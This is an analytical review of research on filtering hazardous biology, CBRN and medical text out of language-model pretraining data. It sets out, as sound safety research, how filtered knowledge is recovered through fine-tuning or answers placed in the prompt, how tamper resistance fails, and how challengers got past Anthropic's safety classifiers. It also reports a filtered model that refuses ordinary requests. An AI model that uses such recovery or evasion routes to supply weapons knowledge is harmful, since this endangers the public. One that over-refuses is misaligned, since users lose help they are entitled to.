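The Deep Ignorance team had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the hazardous papers in two ways. One version contained errors a non-expert would not notice. The other departed radically from the original and repeatedly brought in high-school cell biology. The team then mixed these documents into the annealing-stage data for models trained with the strong filter.

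Deep Ignorance found no convincing evidence that adding the false documents improved on filtering alone. The documents seemed to make the models slightly slower to relearn the biology, as measured by multiple-choice questions, but they also often raised the filtered models' scores.

O'Brien and colleagues had not expected this, since wrong facts should not teach right answers. Their guess is that text with a flavour of biology made the models more at home with the subject's concepts, which helped them exploit weaknesses in the tests. They also suspect that rewriting each paper separately produced a heap of unrelated errors and no consistent false picture for the model to learn. (A simpler possibility is that the subtly altered papers still contained plenty of correct biology.)

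The failure makes the retraining result harder to interpret. If false papers can raise a filtered model's score, then some of the rise after training on real papers may come from familiarity with the vocabulary rather than from recovered facts. The model could therefore have learned less than the 43.43 percent suggests. To test this, researchers could train two copies of the same filtered model for equally long, one on the real papers and the other on thoroughly falsified ones, and compare their cloze scores.

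### The open-book test

An attacker may not need to retrain the model. Putting the missing information in the prompt is often easier, and a model with a search tool can find it without help.

To test this, O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question about the abstract of each of 1,000 hazardous papers. An expert should be able to answer each question from memory, while a non-expert should find it hard without the abstract but trivial with it. They tested the models twice, first "closed-book", with only the question and the options, and then "open-book", with the abstract in the prompt.

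Filtering removed the facts but left the models able to understand text about them. The filtered models did little better than chance on the closed-book test but came close to the baseline on the open-book one. The baseline may have kept its small lead because it could combine the abstract with what it already knew.

Circuit-Breaking did better on the open-book test because it disrupts a model's processing of hazardous biology wherever the text comes from. Filtered models with Circuit-Breaking tended not to answer correctly even when the prompt contained the answer. But further training easily removes this protection, and no model in the experiment withstood fine-tuning followed by the open-book test.

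The open-book test is easy by design. It always includes the right passage, with nothing misleading around it, and a layperson could find the answer. Passing shows that a model can look up a fact, but not that it can find the right papers, notice where they conflict and work out a procedure from them. The experiment did not test that kind of work, where background knowledge might matter much more and the filtered models might fall further behind.

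If a model has a search tool, the result means that filtering does little to keep it from using facts that are easy to find online. O'Brien and colleagues reply in a footnote that if a search tool can find the information, a person could use the tool directly, so the model is likely to add little.

That point is reasonable for single facts but weak for longer work, where a model can save a person a lot of time and effort even if every source is public. O'Brien has since retracted the reply, attributing it to thinking too much about the chatbots of summer 2025. As a counterexample, O'Brien says that someone who already knows how to code can still get "tremendous uplift" from a group of AI agents that run experiments around the clock. In the same post, O'Brien worries that the paper painted "a too rosy picture" of filtering and concludes that filtering alone is not enough for open-weight models.

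The same result can be useful when a developer keeps the weights private. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could train a filtered model and give it access to a database of sensitive biology only for users the company trusts. A vaccine researcher could then use the model with the relevant papers, while other users would have a model that was not trained on those papers and cannot retrieve them.

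## Anthropic's test on weapons text and its later doubts

Deep Ignorance was produced on a modest budget, and its models were released. In the same month, August 2025, Chen and colleagues described a similar test at Anthropic, a company that builds leading models. They filtered text on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, a wider subject than the biology in Deep Ignorance, but published much less detail. They call the models medium-sized without giving a parameter count, and they don't state what share of the corpus they removed.

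Chen and colleagues used a classifier to score every document in the pretraining corpus for harmfulness. They removed the documents that scored above a threshold, pretrained a model on the rest and compared it with a model pretrained on unfiltered text. To test what the models knew about the hazardous subjects, they used questions from WMDP, which cover biology and chemistry but not radiological or nuclear weapons. The effect of removing text about those last two subjects is therefore unknown.

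### The 33 percent figure

The unfiltered model answered 33.7 percent of the WMDP questions correctly and the filtered model 30.8 percent, each plus or minus 0.4 points. Random guessing would score 25 percent, so the unfiltered model was 8.7 points above chance and the filtered model 5.8. The filter removed 2.9 of those 8.7 points, which Chen and colleagues report as a 33 percent reduction.

This ratio is less certain than the two scores, because an error of 0.4 is small next to 33.7 but not next to 8.7. Chen and colleagues don't define the ±0.4. Suppose it is a standard error, the typical size of a chance error, and the errors in the two scores are independent. The standard error of the share that the filtered model kept is then

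(5.8 / 8.7) × √((0.4 / 5.8)² + (0.4 / 8.7)²) ≈ 0.055

That puts the loss at 33 percent with a standard error of 5.5 points, for a 95 percent range of about 22 to 44 percent. If the ±0.4 is itself a 95 percent range, the loss lies between about 28 and 39 percent. Chance is a poor explanation for the drop on either reading, because even on the more cautious one, 2.9 points is five times the standard error of the difference between the models.

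The real uncertainty is probably larger than ±0.4. A score depends partly on which questions happen to be in the test. For a model that gets a third of them right, this alone gives a standard error of about 0.8 points on all 3,668 questions in the released version of WMDP, and more on the subset that leaves out computer security. So the ±0.4 probably measures something narrower, such as variation between repeated tests of one model. It may also leave out differences between training runs on identical text. Some of the error from the choice of questions cancels when the two models are compared, because both answered the same ones.

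The choice of threshold is another reason for caution. Chen and colleagues tried several thresholds and based their headline result on one of them, 0.939. When someone picks the most attractive of several noisy results, chance has probably made it look slightly better than it should.

### What a baseline so near chance can show

If a model has learned the answers to some questions and picks at random on the rest, a score of 33.7 percent means it has learned about 11.6 percent of the answers, and a score of 30.8 percent means about 7.7 percent. Under this simple assumption, the filter removed the answers to roughly four questions in every hundred.

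That is enough to show that the baseline learned something from the flagged documents that it did not learn elsewhere, but it is weak evidence about how filtering would affect a model that can answer most of the questions. A less capable model has mostly learned facts that many documents repeat, including documents that no classifier would flag. A more capable model also learns rare facts that appear in a few specialised papers. A filter might remove those facts more completely, because there are fewer copies to miss. Or filtering might work less well, because a more capable model can infer more from harmless text. A single pair of models with scores near chance can't show which effect is larger.

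The 33 percent could also understate how much knowledge the filter removed, because part of each score may come from test-taking habits such as choosing the longest answer. If three of the baseline's 8.7 points came from such habits, and the filtered model kept those three points, then the filter removed 2.9 of the remaining 5.7 points, or about half of the actual knowledge. Cloze scores would help settle this, but Chen and colleagues report none.

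The filtered model still scored above chance. Deep Ignorance reported somewhat stronger multiple-choice results, with losses of 42 and 50 percent from a baseline about twice as far above chance.

### The cost to science, prose, code and mathematics

Chen and colleagues checked the retain domain in five ways: the chemistry and biology questions in MMLU, which they call natural science; all of MMLU; a set of mathematics questions; how well the models predicted prose; and how well they predicted computer code. Natural science matters most here because it is closest to the forget domain.

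For the multiple-choice tests, they calculated the share of above-chance performance that the filtered model kept. For prose and code they used perplexity, which is the number e raised to the power of the loss. Lower perplexity is better, so they turned it round:

score = 2 − (perplexity of the filtered model / perplexity of the baseline)

A score of 1 means that filtering made no difference. Filtering did not seem to hurt natural science, MMLU, prose or code. The mathematics results were noisier, and the filtered models did worse than the baseline at some thresholds and better at others. At the threshold of 0.939, Chen and colleagues found no significant drop on any of the five measures.

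The two kinds of score are hard to compare. Suppose filtering had raised the perplexity of code by 2 percent. The score would be 0.98, which looks negligible beside a 33 percent drop on WMDP. But a 2 percent rise in perplexity is a rise of about 0.02 in loss. If the baseline's loss were 2, and loss were proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05 (an invented exponent), a developer would need about 22 percent more compute to reverse it. A bar on a chart that is almost level with the baseline can therefore hide a decline that a company would care about. There is no sign that Chen and colleagues' filter caused such a decline, but their measure would make it easy to overlook.

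The natural science result, like the biology result in Deep Ignorance, is based on too few questions. MMLU has roughly 750 school and college questions on chemistry and biology, and the scores of two equally able models could differ by nearly five points through luck alone, if their answers are independent. For models that score around 35 percent, that might be half of their margin above chance.

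With a lower threshold, the filter removes more hazardous documents but also more ordinary chemistry and biology. Chen and colleagues observed that an overly aggressive filter mainly harms performance in natural science, so they judged their filters by how far WMDP scores fell for a given drop in science performance.

Anthropic's threshold of 0.939 looks lenient. If the scores run from 0 to 1, as they do for most classifiers, it removes only documents rated very likely to be harmful. O'Brien's team set its threshold at about 1 percent and accepted the loss of a lot of harmless text. The two numbers aren't directly comparable because the classifiers' scales differ, but deleting text more cautiously may be one reason Anthropic's filter had a smaller effect.

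### Why the best-scoring classifier made the filter fail

Before pretraining, Chen and colleagues compared several ways of detecting CBRN text. The method that needed the least computation used a list of worrying names and terms to measure how densely they appear in a document. FastText, a very fast classifier, classifies a document by its words and pairs of neighbouring words. Another method compared an ordinary model with a "canary" model specialised in harmful text. If the canary predicted a document much better, the document was probably harmful.

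The two most successful methods used a "constitution", a set of rules about which content is harmful. In one, Chen and colleagues gave the rules to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large and expensive model at the time, and asked it to flag violations. In the other, they fine-tuned a much smaller model on text labelled as harmful or harmless.

They had no labelled documents to test these methods on, so they generated some. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered harmless science questions from MMLU to produce the harmless documents, and a version without safety training answered WMDP questions to produce the harmful ones. The team measured success with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged documents that are harmful) with recall (the share of harmful documents that the method flags):

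F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A perfect classifier scores 1. The prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.96 and the small fine-tuned model 0.94.

Running Claude 3.5 Sonnet over the whole corpus would have cost too much, so Chen and colleagues scanned it with the small model. They then tried adding the list of names as a second way to flag documents, but this brought no consistent benefit, perhaps because the small model already caught most of the same documents. They also built a two-step filter that combined the small model with the prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

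The two-step filter removed weapons text but failed at its purpose, because it did not lower the model's WMDP score on weapons questions. This is surprising, since the second step used the best classifier. The score rose slightly, but the rise means little. If ±0.4 is a standard error, the relative score is uncertain by about six points when a filter has no effect.

Chen and colleagues suspect that real pretraining documents differ too much from the synthetic ones. This is likely, since a Claude model wrote every synthetic document as an answer to an exam question, whereas a web corpus contains papers, patents, forum threads and badly scanned manuals. They also suggest that harm is too subtle to define in a prompt, and that a model learns the boundary between harmful and harmless text better from labelled examples.

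The choice of WMDP as the test may also have contributed. Many of its questions are about harmless-looking precursors of dangerous knowledge. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet's role in the second step was to clear documents that the small model had flagged by mistake, it may have cleared papers that are harmless in themselves but contain the answers. In that case, the two-step filter performed worse on WMDP partly because it applied a stricter standard for what counts as harmful. Chen and colleagues don't report which documents the second step put back, so this can't be checked.

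Whatever the cause, a high score on labelled documents did not predict how well a filter would work. A developer choosing between filters may have to pretrain a model on data filtered by each. Chen and colleagues looked through samples of the flagged documents and found the CBRN content they wanted to remove, but such a check can't show what a filter has missed.

The researchers did not test how much of the lost ability an attacker could recover by fine-tuning the filtered model or putting information in the prompt, an important question they left to future work.

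### Jerry Wei's account of why Anthropic chose otherwise

Anthropic presented filtering as a success in its 2025 post. But in 2026 Jerry Wei, who works on preventing misuse at Anthropic, wrote on X that the company had looked into filtering as a protection against chemical and biological weapons and decided it was not the right fit.

Wei granted that if a model knows little about a dangerous subject, its developer has less to fear from users who trick it or thieves who steal its weights. But removing only text directly about the weapons had "relatively small effects on AI capabilities in these domains". Broader filtering gave mixed results. Wei thought that more research might have improved them, but probably only by removing so much biology and chemistry that the models would be far less useful to scientists. Wei also expected filtering to matter less as models do more of their own research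 with search tools. Anthropic had also tried to filter the material that these tools retrieve, but did not find that this gave enough assurance.

Wei's first point is consistent with the published experiment. Losing a third of the score above chance, which was under three points of raw accuracy, clearly shows that filtering has an effect, but it is a small loss if the goal is a safe model. Wei's claim about broad filtering goes further than anything in the 2025 post, where Chen and colleagues wrote that they could separate harmful from harmless data without severely compromising usefulness. Wei gave no scores, model sizes or description of the filters, so it is unclear whether Anthropic ran larger experiments after August 2025 or judged the same ones by a stricter standard.

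Kyle O'Brien welcomed the account but asked for evidence before anyone changed their mind about filtering. He asked whether Anthropic had run these experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones, whether the filter was a plain list of banned words or a multi-stage pipeline, and how the loss of dangerous ability compared with the loss of neighbouring scientific knowledge. He also asked whether the company had replaced the removed documents with harmless ones from the same field or tried to repair the damage with further training on safe text, and whether the tests were textbook questions or realistic tasks that experts had designed.

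Some details of the 2025 experiment are public. Chen and colleagues pretrained real models, used a trained classifier and tested with textbook questions. They replaced the removed documents with others from a larger pool of data, but they don't mention favouring harmless biology and chemistry, which O'Brien considers important. No such details are public for anything else Wei had in mind.

Other people who replied to Wei noticed how much of the case depends on forecasts. Wei expects search tools to weaken filtering and thinks that better results would likely require removing too much science. These expectations are reasonable, but they are not measurements. Cost is unlikely to prevent a proper test, at least with small models. One person who replied estimated that pretraining a 6-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens costs about $20,000. Secrecy is a more likely reason for the lack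 of published results. In Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons?* (2025), a researcher attributed the AI companies' silence about pretraining to competition and worries about copyright.

### Filtering or classifiers

Anthropic's preferred safeguard is a set of classifiers that read users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous ones. The evidence for these classifiers is better documented. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a public challenge in which people tried to get past an earlier version and obtain answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who succeeded on the first question, only four succeeded on all eight, after an average of about 50 hours' work. The classifiers that Anthropic later deployed were smaller and had to block fewer harmless requests, so they may be easier to get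 past. Further testing found a few potentially effective ways around the safeguards, and Anthropic says it has remedies for all of them.

According to one reply to Wei, filtering adds little even if it works perfectly. A model with a search tool can still find the dangerous information, so the developer needs a monitor to stop it, and a working monitor makes the filter unnecessary. This is a good argument against relying on filtering alone, but it counts against filtering at all only if the monitor almost never fails. When an attacker gets past the monitor, a model that lacks the knowledge may still give worse help, particularly if it has no search tool.

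The argument also doesn't apply to models whose weights anyone can download. A company runs its classifiers on its own computers, and a user who runs the model elsewhere can leave them out. O'Brien made this distinction in a reply to Wei, saying that developers of closed models can reasonably debate trade-offs because they have other protections, but developers who release the weights lack those protections.

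O'Brien also questioned whether filtering has to hinder science so much. Only a small minority of users need expert knowledge of dangerous biology, so a developer could pretrain one filtered model for general release and continue pretraining a copy on the removed text for biologists who register in advance. Further training can restore filtered knowledge, which is a weakness in open models but would be useful here. In Deep Ignorance, an inexpensive run on the removed papers raised the filtered models' scores, though O'Brien described them as still well below the baseline. A company could spend far more on this training, but it is unclear whether a model that learns a subject so late can understand it as well as one that learned it throughout pretraining.

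Anthropic raises a related objection in *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, which introduces a different technique. The company calls filtering "a blunt instrument" because it produces a single model with fixed abilities. Offering one version with advanced virology knowledge and one without would require training two models, which is prohibitively expensive for the largest ones. O'Brien's proposal would avoid most of that cost because both versions share the same pretraining and only the second gets more. It would not help where dangerous and ordinary knowledge are too entangled to separate, a problem Anthropic acknowledges its new technique also has.

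### Claude Opus 4

Released models could provide evidence at a much larger scale, but only if their developers describe the filter and compare the model with an unfiltered one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4, which the company released in May 2025, does not allow such a comparison. It describes the cleaning of the training data only in general terms, "including deduplication and classification", and doesn't specify whether the classification was meant to catch weapons text.

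Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with extra protections because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training to build CBRN weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists deployment measures that include classifiers, monitoring, rewards for reporting weaknesses, and controls on who gets exemptions, but not a pretraining filter. If Anthropic filtered weapons text for this model, it did not count on the filter to meet its own standard.

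Some test results are what one might expect from a filtered model. On 33 questions about biological weapons, Claude Opus 4 beat human experts on 17, while the older and generally weaker Claude Sonnet 3.7 beat them on 18. But Claude Opus 4 was clearly more useful for longer tasks. People who used it to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon scored 2.53 times as high as people with only the internet, compared with 1.53 times for those who used Claude Sonnet 3.7.

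This pattern can't be credited to a filter, because the two models differ in many ways besides their data, and a difference of one question in 33 is negligible. Anthropic considers the scores on those questions unreliable because they depend on human graders. It also gives its models search tools for tests of knowledge, so a good answer may come from a search rather than from pretraining.

### OpenAI's comparison of two models

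OpenAI came closer to a test of filtering when it prepared to release gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download. It removed harmful text from the pretraining data, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", by reusing the CBRN filters from GPT-4o. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) explain in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that the company also cut several biology datasets to about half their size.

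To test whether this filtering had made a difference, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with OpenAI's o4-mini, whose biology data had not been filtered in the same way. The two models score about equally on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and AIME, a mathematics competition, so gpt-oss should have scored lower on biology if the filtering had worked. The researchers trained o4-mini to stop refusing dangerous requests, as they had done with gpt-oss, so that refusals would not distort the scores. The two models then scored about equally on biology too, and the researchers concluded that filtering "did not lead to easy wins".

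This is probably what O'Brien had in mind when writing, in August 2025, that Anthropic's positive results were hard to reconcile with "OpenAI's negative results". The conflict is weaker than it looks, because OpenAI had no matched baseline. The two models are separate products, and any other difference in their training could have made up for lost biology knowledge. Their similar GPQA scores don't fully solve this, since GPQA includes biology questions. If removing the data had weakened gpt-oss in biology, its GPQA score would also have fallen a little, so it would have to be better at something else to match the other model's score.

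The comparison also does little to test the removal of hazardous text. Wallace and colleagues identify the halving of biology data as the difference between the models, and o4-mini may well have gone through the same CBRN filter, which OpenAI had built for an older model. Halving the data on a subject is much milder than removing it. OpenAI trained gpt-oss on trillions of tokens, so if biology made up a similar share of the text in both cases, half of OpenAI's biology text was still more than all the biology in the 550 billion tokens used to train the unfiltered baseline in Deep Ignorance.

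Wallace and colleagues infer that if having twice as much biology text gave o4-mini no advantage, an attacker may not gain much by training gpt-oss on more of it. But they did not try this, and they list as a limitation that restoring the documents removed by the CBRN filter might make the model more capable.

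## Filtering medical text by document and by token

The filters described so far delete whole documents. If a page about hydroponic farming mentions salmonella once, such a filter must either keep or delete the entire page. In January 2026, Rathi and Radford compared this approach with filtering individual tokens. They trained series of models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, some on a full corpus of educational web pages and others on versions filtered to remove medical text. Biology was the subject closest to medicine that the filters were meant to keep.

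### Medicine in place of weapons

Medicine is a workable substitute for weapons knowledge in models this small because it depends on many facts, some of which even a small model learns from educational pages. Thousands of medical exam questions also already exist. Medicine overlaps with biology, much as dangerous virology overlaps with ordinary virology.

Rathi and Radford defined medicine mostly by the topics in the medical exams they planned to use, so their filter was fitted to the tests, as in Deep Ignorance. They counted symptoms, treatments, drugs, human physiology, virology and immunology as medicine, but not epidemiology, psychiatry, childcare, or genetics and biochemistry without a medical use.

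Medicine is far more common on the web than weapons knowledge. Rathi and Radford's document classifier rated 18 percent of their documents as medical, whereas the extra weak filter in Deep Ignorance rated only 0.94 percent of web documents as more likely hazardous than not. Because a baseline model learns more about a common subject, the effects of filtering may look larger here than they would for a rare one.

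### Three kinds of filter

Document filtering works as in Anthropic's experiment, by discarding every document that a classifier scores above a threshold.

Loss masking keeps every document but multiplies the loss on medical tokens by zero, so the model isn't trained to predict them. The model still uses those tokens as context for predicting later ones. For example, one page in the corpus reports that a skin disease called leishmaniasis is spreading in Syria because of poor waste management. Even if the loss on the disease's name is masked, a model could learn that the name tends to come before mentions of waste.

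Token removal prevents this too. It replaces every medical token with the same placeholder and masks the loss on it, so the model receives the position of each removed token but not its identity.

### Why removing tokens spares more biology

According to the token classifier, only about 23 percent of documents in the corpus contain no medical tokens, and 37 percent are more than a tenth medical. The remaining 40 percent or so contain a small amount of medical text, which a document filter can remove only by discarding most of the corpus.

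Only about half of the tokens in the documents that the document classifier flagged concerned medicine. If flagged documents are as long on average as the rest, removing 18 percent of documents also removes harmless text amounting to about 9 percent of the corpus. Much of that text is probably biology, which often appears beside medicine. A token filter can keep it and still remove medical sentences from documents that the classifier did not flag.

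Rathi and Radford found that token filtering could reduce a model's medical knowledge as much as document filtering does, with less damage to its knowledge of biology. Later results neither confirm nor refute this. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) compared both filters with a different method. In its models with 1.03 billion parameters, token removal raised the loss on medical questions 2.4 times as much as document filtering did, and the loss on biology questions 2.3 times as much. A fair comparison would require adjusting the two filters to do equal damage to medical knowledge, which *DETER* did not do. A document filter strict enough to match token removal on medicine might have damaged biology more than token removal did.

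### Finding the medical tokens

Labelled documents are easy to get, but nobody has a large collection of text with each medical word marked. Rathi and Radford made one with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a language model's internal activity into thousands of separate features, many of which respond to a recognisable kind of content. They took a published autoencoder for Google's Gemma 2 9B and used one Claude model to describe each feature and another to identify which descriptions were medical. They then dropped features with unreliable descriptions, which left 600 medical features.

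They labelled a token as medical if at least two of these features responded to it at four standard deviations above their average. Then they extended each label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one medical feature, and repeated this until no new tokens were labelled. The second step matters because knowledge is often expressed in phrases. In "insert the catheter", the filter should catch the whole instruction, not just the last word.

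Running a 9-billion-parameter model over the entire corpus would have taken too much compute, so the researchers used the labels to train a classifier that needed less. It combines a model that reads text forwards with one that reads it backwards, because a word like "virus" can be a medical term or a computer security term depending on the words on either side. On web pages it had not seen, the classifier scored an F1 of 0.894. ModernBERT-Large, which Deep Ignorance used for its document classifier, scored 0.812 on the same task.

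Running the classifier over the corpus took several percent as much computation as training the 1.8-billion-parameter model, according to a rough estimate from the models' sizes. That share would be smaller for a larger model trained on the same text.

### What a slowdown of 7,000 means

For the 1.8-billion-parameter models, Rathi and Radford report a compute slowdown on medical text of about 7,000-fold for token removal and about 30-fold for document filtering. An unfiltered model would need about one seven-thousandth of the compute to predict medical text as poorly as the model trained with token removal.

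These ratios are easier to picture as model sizes. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. A common rule for dividing compute between the two is 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio that, according to Epoch AI's *Chinchilla scaling*, researchers used for a 70-billion-parameter model called Chinchilla. If every model follows this rule, compute grows with the square of the number of parameters:

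size of the equivalent unfiltered model = size of the filtered model / √slowdown

The largest model has 1,816 million parameters. For token filtering, the square root of 7,000 is about 84, so on medical text the model performs like an unfiltered one with about 22 million parameters, which is very small for a language model. For document filtering, the square root of 30 is about 5.5, so the model performs like an unfiltered one with about 330 million, between a fifth and a sixth of its size.

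The figure for document filtering is well supported, because Rathi and Radford trained baselines with 224 million and 521 million parameters, on either side of 330 million. The figure of 7,000 for token removal is less well supported. A baseline with 61 million parameters, the smallest size in the main series, would use about 1/890 of the largest model's compute, so any slowdown above 890 would have to be extrapolated beyond the models on the curve. The 7,000 figure is nearly eight times 890.

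The paper's appendix nevertheless describes the calculation as interpolation, which means estimating a value between measured points. This would be correct if the curve also included a 13-million-parameter model. The appendix lists a design of that size, which Rathi and Radford used elsewhere to build a deliberately weak classifier. But it would be a poor reference point for the curve, because it has only two layers and almost all of its parameters are in the table that stores its vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens. With or without it, the 7,000 figure depends on very small models following the same curve as larger ones.

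A small error in the loss would also change the estimated slowdown a lot. With the same invented exponent of −0.05 as before, a slowdown of 7,000 would correspond to a loss 56 percent above the baseline's, and a slowdown of 30 to a loss about 19 percent above it. If the estimate of the loss were off by 5 percent, the 7,000 could be anything from about 2,600 to 18,600, so it is safer to read it as "thousands". An error of that size would not account for the gap between the two filters.

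### Why the slowdown grows

The slowdown was smaller for smaller models. The appendix explains this growth by the slopes of the loss curves: on medical text, the loss of filtered models falls more slowly with added compute than the loss of unfiltered ones. Write C for compute, a·C^(−α) for the baseline's loss and b·C^(−β) for the filtered model's, with β smaller than α. Setting the two losses equal and solving for the ratio of compute gives

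slowdown = (b/a)^(1/α) × C^(1 − β/α)

Because β is smaller than α, the exponent of C is positive and the slowdown keeps rising as models grow. If β were 80 percent of α, ten times as much compute would multiply the slowdown by about 1.6. The formula holds only while both curves keep their slopes. Rathi and Radford suggest that a sufficiently capable model might learn a subject from the few examples the filter misses, which would bend the filtered curve downwards.

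The filter also has to start early. Rathi and Radford switched on loss masking at different points in training, in models of up to 521 million parameters, and found that waiting until 40 percent of the way through made filtering about ten times less effective. They infer that a developer could add dual-use text back late in training at a reasonable cost and offer the resulting model to trusted users, much as O'Brien has proposed. The delay experiment doesn't test this, because it included medical text at the start and removed it later.

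### Exams and free answers

Loss is an indirect measure, so Rathi and Radford also tested their largest models on multiple-choice questions, after some training on the format. The filtered models scored near chance on MedMCQA, drawn from Indian medical entrance exams, and MedQA-USMLE, modelled on the United States licensing exam. Token filtering slightly lowered scores on the biology subjects in MMLU and had no visible effect on its other science subjects or on the humanities. The token-filtered models scored lower than the document-filtered one on MedQA-USMLE and MMLU's medical subjects, but matched it on everything in the retain domain. Cloze tests of the base models gave similar results.

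These scores and the loss measurements agree on which filter removes more medical knowledge. The scores can't show that one filter removes hundreds of times more than the other, because a score can't fall meaningfully below chance. As in Deep Ignorance, MMLU has too few biology questions to reveal a modest decline in biology knowledge.

Multiple-choice exams also don't show how a model would answer a user's questions, so Rathi and Radford trained the models to chat and asked them questions from HealthSearchQA, a collection of commonly searched health questions. Claude Sonnet 4 judged the answers.

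The sample answers in the appendix are more informative than the scores. When asked how adults usually get botulism, the baseline model correctly named contaminated food and the bacterium responsible. The document-filtered model also mentioned food, but attributed botulism to salmonella and mould toxins. The model trained with loss masking listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes. The model trained with token removal described botulism as the formation of a new cell through cell division, then repeated itself. When asked how to tell a cold from Covid, it defined a cold as a lack of heat, usually below 10 degrees Celsius.

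In these answers, the document-filtered model gets the subject roughly right but the facts wrong, while the token-filtered models seem not to have learned what the words mean. They use everyday senses ("cold" as low temperature) or describe related biology instead.

The size of the effect is less certain, because the paper gives different ratios in its text and in its chart caption. According to the caption, token filtering reduced correctness by a factor of up to 20, and relevance and coherence by a factor of 3. Such ratios are unstable when the filtered model gets almost nothing right. If a baseline answered 40 questions in 100 correctly, a filtered model with two correct answers would be 20 times worse, but one with four would be only 10 times worse. Either way, document filtering did less damage than token filtering. On 3,000 general requests from the Alpaca collection, all the models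 did about equally well, with a very slight decline after filtering.

### Further training, compared with unlearning

Rathi and Radford also tested how quickly further training on medical text could undo the filtering. They compared the filters with RMU, the unlearning method that Li and colleagues published with WMDP. RMU trains a finished model so that its internal activity on unwanted text points in a random direction, while its activity on other text stays the same. Rathi and Radford used medical papers from PubMed as the unwanted text and old books from Project Gutenberg as the text to protect.

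They then fine-tuned every model on PubMed papers, using the learning rate that worked fastest for each, and counted the tokens needed to bring its medical loss down to the unfiltered baseline's. At 1.8 billion parameters, undoing token removal took 13 times as many tokens as undoing RMU, while undoing loss masking took 3 times as many and undoing document filtering 1.5 times. Elsewhere the paper gives the largest advantage as 10 times. The RMU model started with about three times the medical loss of the token-removal model, but most of the difference disappeared within a couple of steps. Circuit-Breaking showed the same pattern in Deep Ignorance.

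Filtering's advantage over RMU grew with model size. For larger models, an attacker needed a smaller fraction of the original training compute to undo any of these methods, but that fraction fell more slowly for filtering than for RMU.

Even filtering that produces a slowdown in the thousands can evidently be undone with very little text. In their 1.03-billion-parameter models, Glarou and Jaggi needed about 100,000 tokens of PubMed text to undo document filtering by this measure and 230,000 to undo token removal. The larger figure is about a thousandth of 1 percent of the text used in pretraining.

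This is probably due in part to measuring recovery by loss on PubMed papers. The baseline learned its medicine from educational web pages, and PubMed papers have their own vocabulary and style. Fine-tuning on a few dozen papers teaches a filtered model that style, which lowers its loss on other papers even if it has learned little medicine. The filtered model can therefore match the baseline's loss without matching its medical knowledge. Deep Ignorance measured recovery with a set of biology questions, and its filtered model needed roughly 190 million tokens to catch up on the multiple-choice version. The two experiments differ in subject, model size and much else, but the nearly thousandfold gap in tokens suggests that the choice of measure matters a great deal.

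### How much wrong labels matter

A developer filtering weapons text may have worse labels than Rathi and Radford had for medicine. To see what that would cost, they flipped some of their classifier's labels at random, from medical to non-medical and the reverse, and trained models of up to 521 million parameters on the results. If the classifier is right with probability a and each label flips with probability r, the share of wrong labels is

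error = 1 − a(1 − r) − r(1 − a)

A classifier with an accuracy of 0.89 has an error rate of 11 percent, and flipping one label in ten raises it to about 19 percent. The slowdown fell steeply with the first few extra errors and then levelled off, so a small drop in accuracy reduces the slowdown more for a good classifier than for a bad one.

Random flips leave scattered words from every medical topic in the corpus, but real classifiers tend to make systematic mistakes. A classifier that missed a whole topic, such as the handling of a certain toxin, would leave the model's knowledge of that topic intact, even if the classifier's average error looked low. The experiment provides little evidence about that case.

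A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by lowering its threshold. This removes nearly all the medical text along with a good deal of harmless text, but a large enough model can still learn the retain domain from what is left. As models grew, stricter filters brought them closer to the ideal of high medical loss and low loss elsewhere. Stricter filters also made the models worse at everything, so compensating this way takes more compute.

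Token classifiers worked well even with crude labels. Rathi and Radford labelled whole documents or sentences and gave each token the label of the text around it. The resulting filters were only marginally worse, though the gap widened as models grew. In another test, they trained a weak classifier on top of a 13-million-parameter model and used its labels to train a stronger one. The stronger classifier outperformed the weak one when classifying tokens, but did consistently worse when classifying documents.

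Rathi and Radford also found that classifiers with higher F1 scores made better filters. This seems to contradict Chen and colleagues, whose best-scoring method failed when they used it on real data. The test data may explain the difference. Chen and colleagues scored their classifiers on exam answers written by a Claude model, while Rathi and Radford used web pages from the same collection as their pretraining corpus.

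Even a perfect classifier of this type would identify text *about* medicine, which is not quite the same as text that makes a model better at medicine, since some medical passages may teach nothing while other, harmless-looking ones may teach useful skills. Rathi and Radford suggest selecting tokens by their measured influence on the model. *Bergson* (2026), a paper on an open-source tool for tracing a model's behaviour back to its training data, includes a small trial of this idea. The trial fine-tunes the strongly filtered Deep Ignorance model on 130 million tokens, mostly WMDP's biology papers. Removing the tokens with the most influence on the biology test raised the loss on that test by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for removing tokens at random. The trial covers only fine-tuning and doesn't include a topic classifier, which would be a more interesting comparison than random removal.

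### Teaching filtered models to refuse

A developer would still want a filtered model to decline dangerous questions, if only because it may otherwise give confident but nonsensical answers. Filtering could plausibly make refusal harder, since a model that has never read about a subject may not recognise it. Earlier work on toxic language had suggested this.

Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their largest chat models to refuse HealthSearchQA questions in a single sentence and to answer Alpaca requests normally. They tested the models on new prompts from both collections and repeated the training with three random seeds. The model trained with token removal refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered baseline, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary requests. The model trained with loss masking refused health questions slightly less often than the baseline.

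The document-filtered model did badly. It refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions, so it had learned to refuse requests in general rather than medical ones in particular. It did somewhat better when the models signalled refusal with a single special token, but it still came last.

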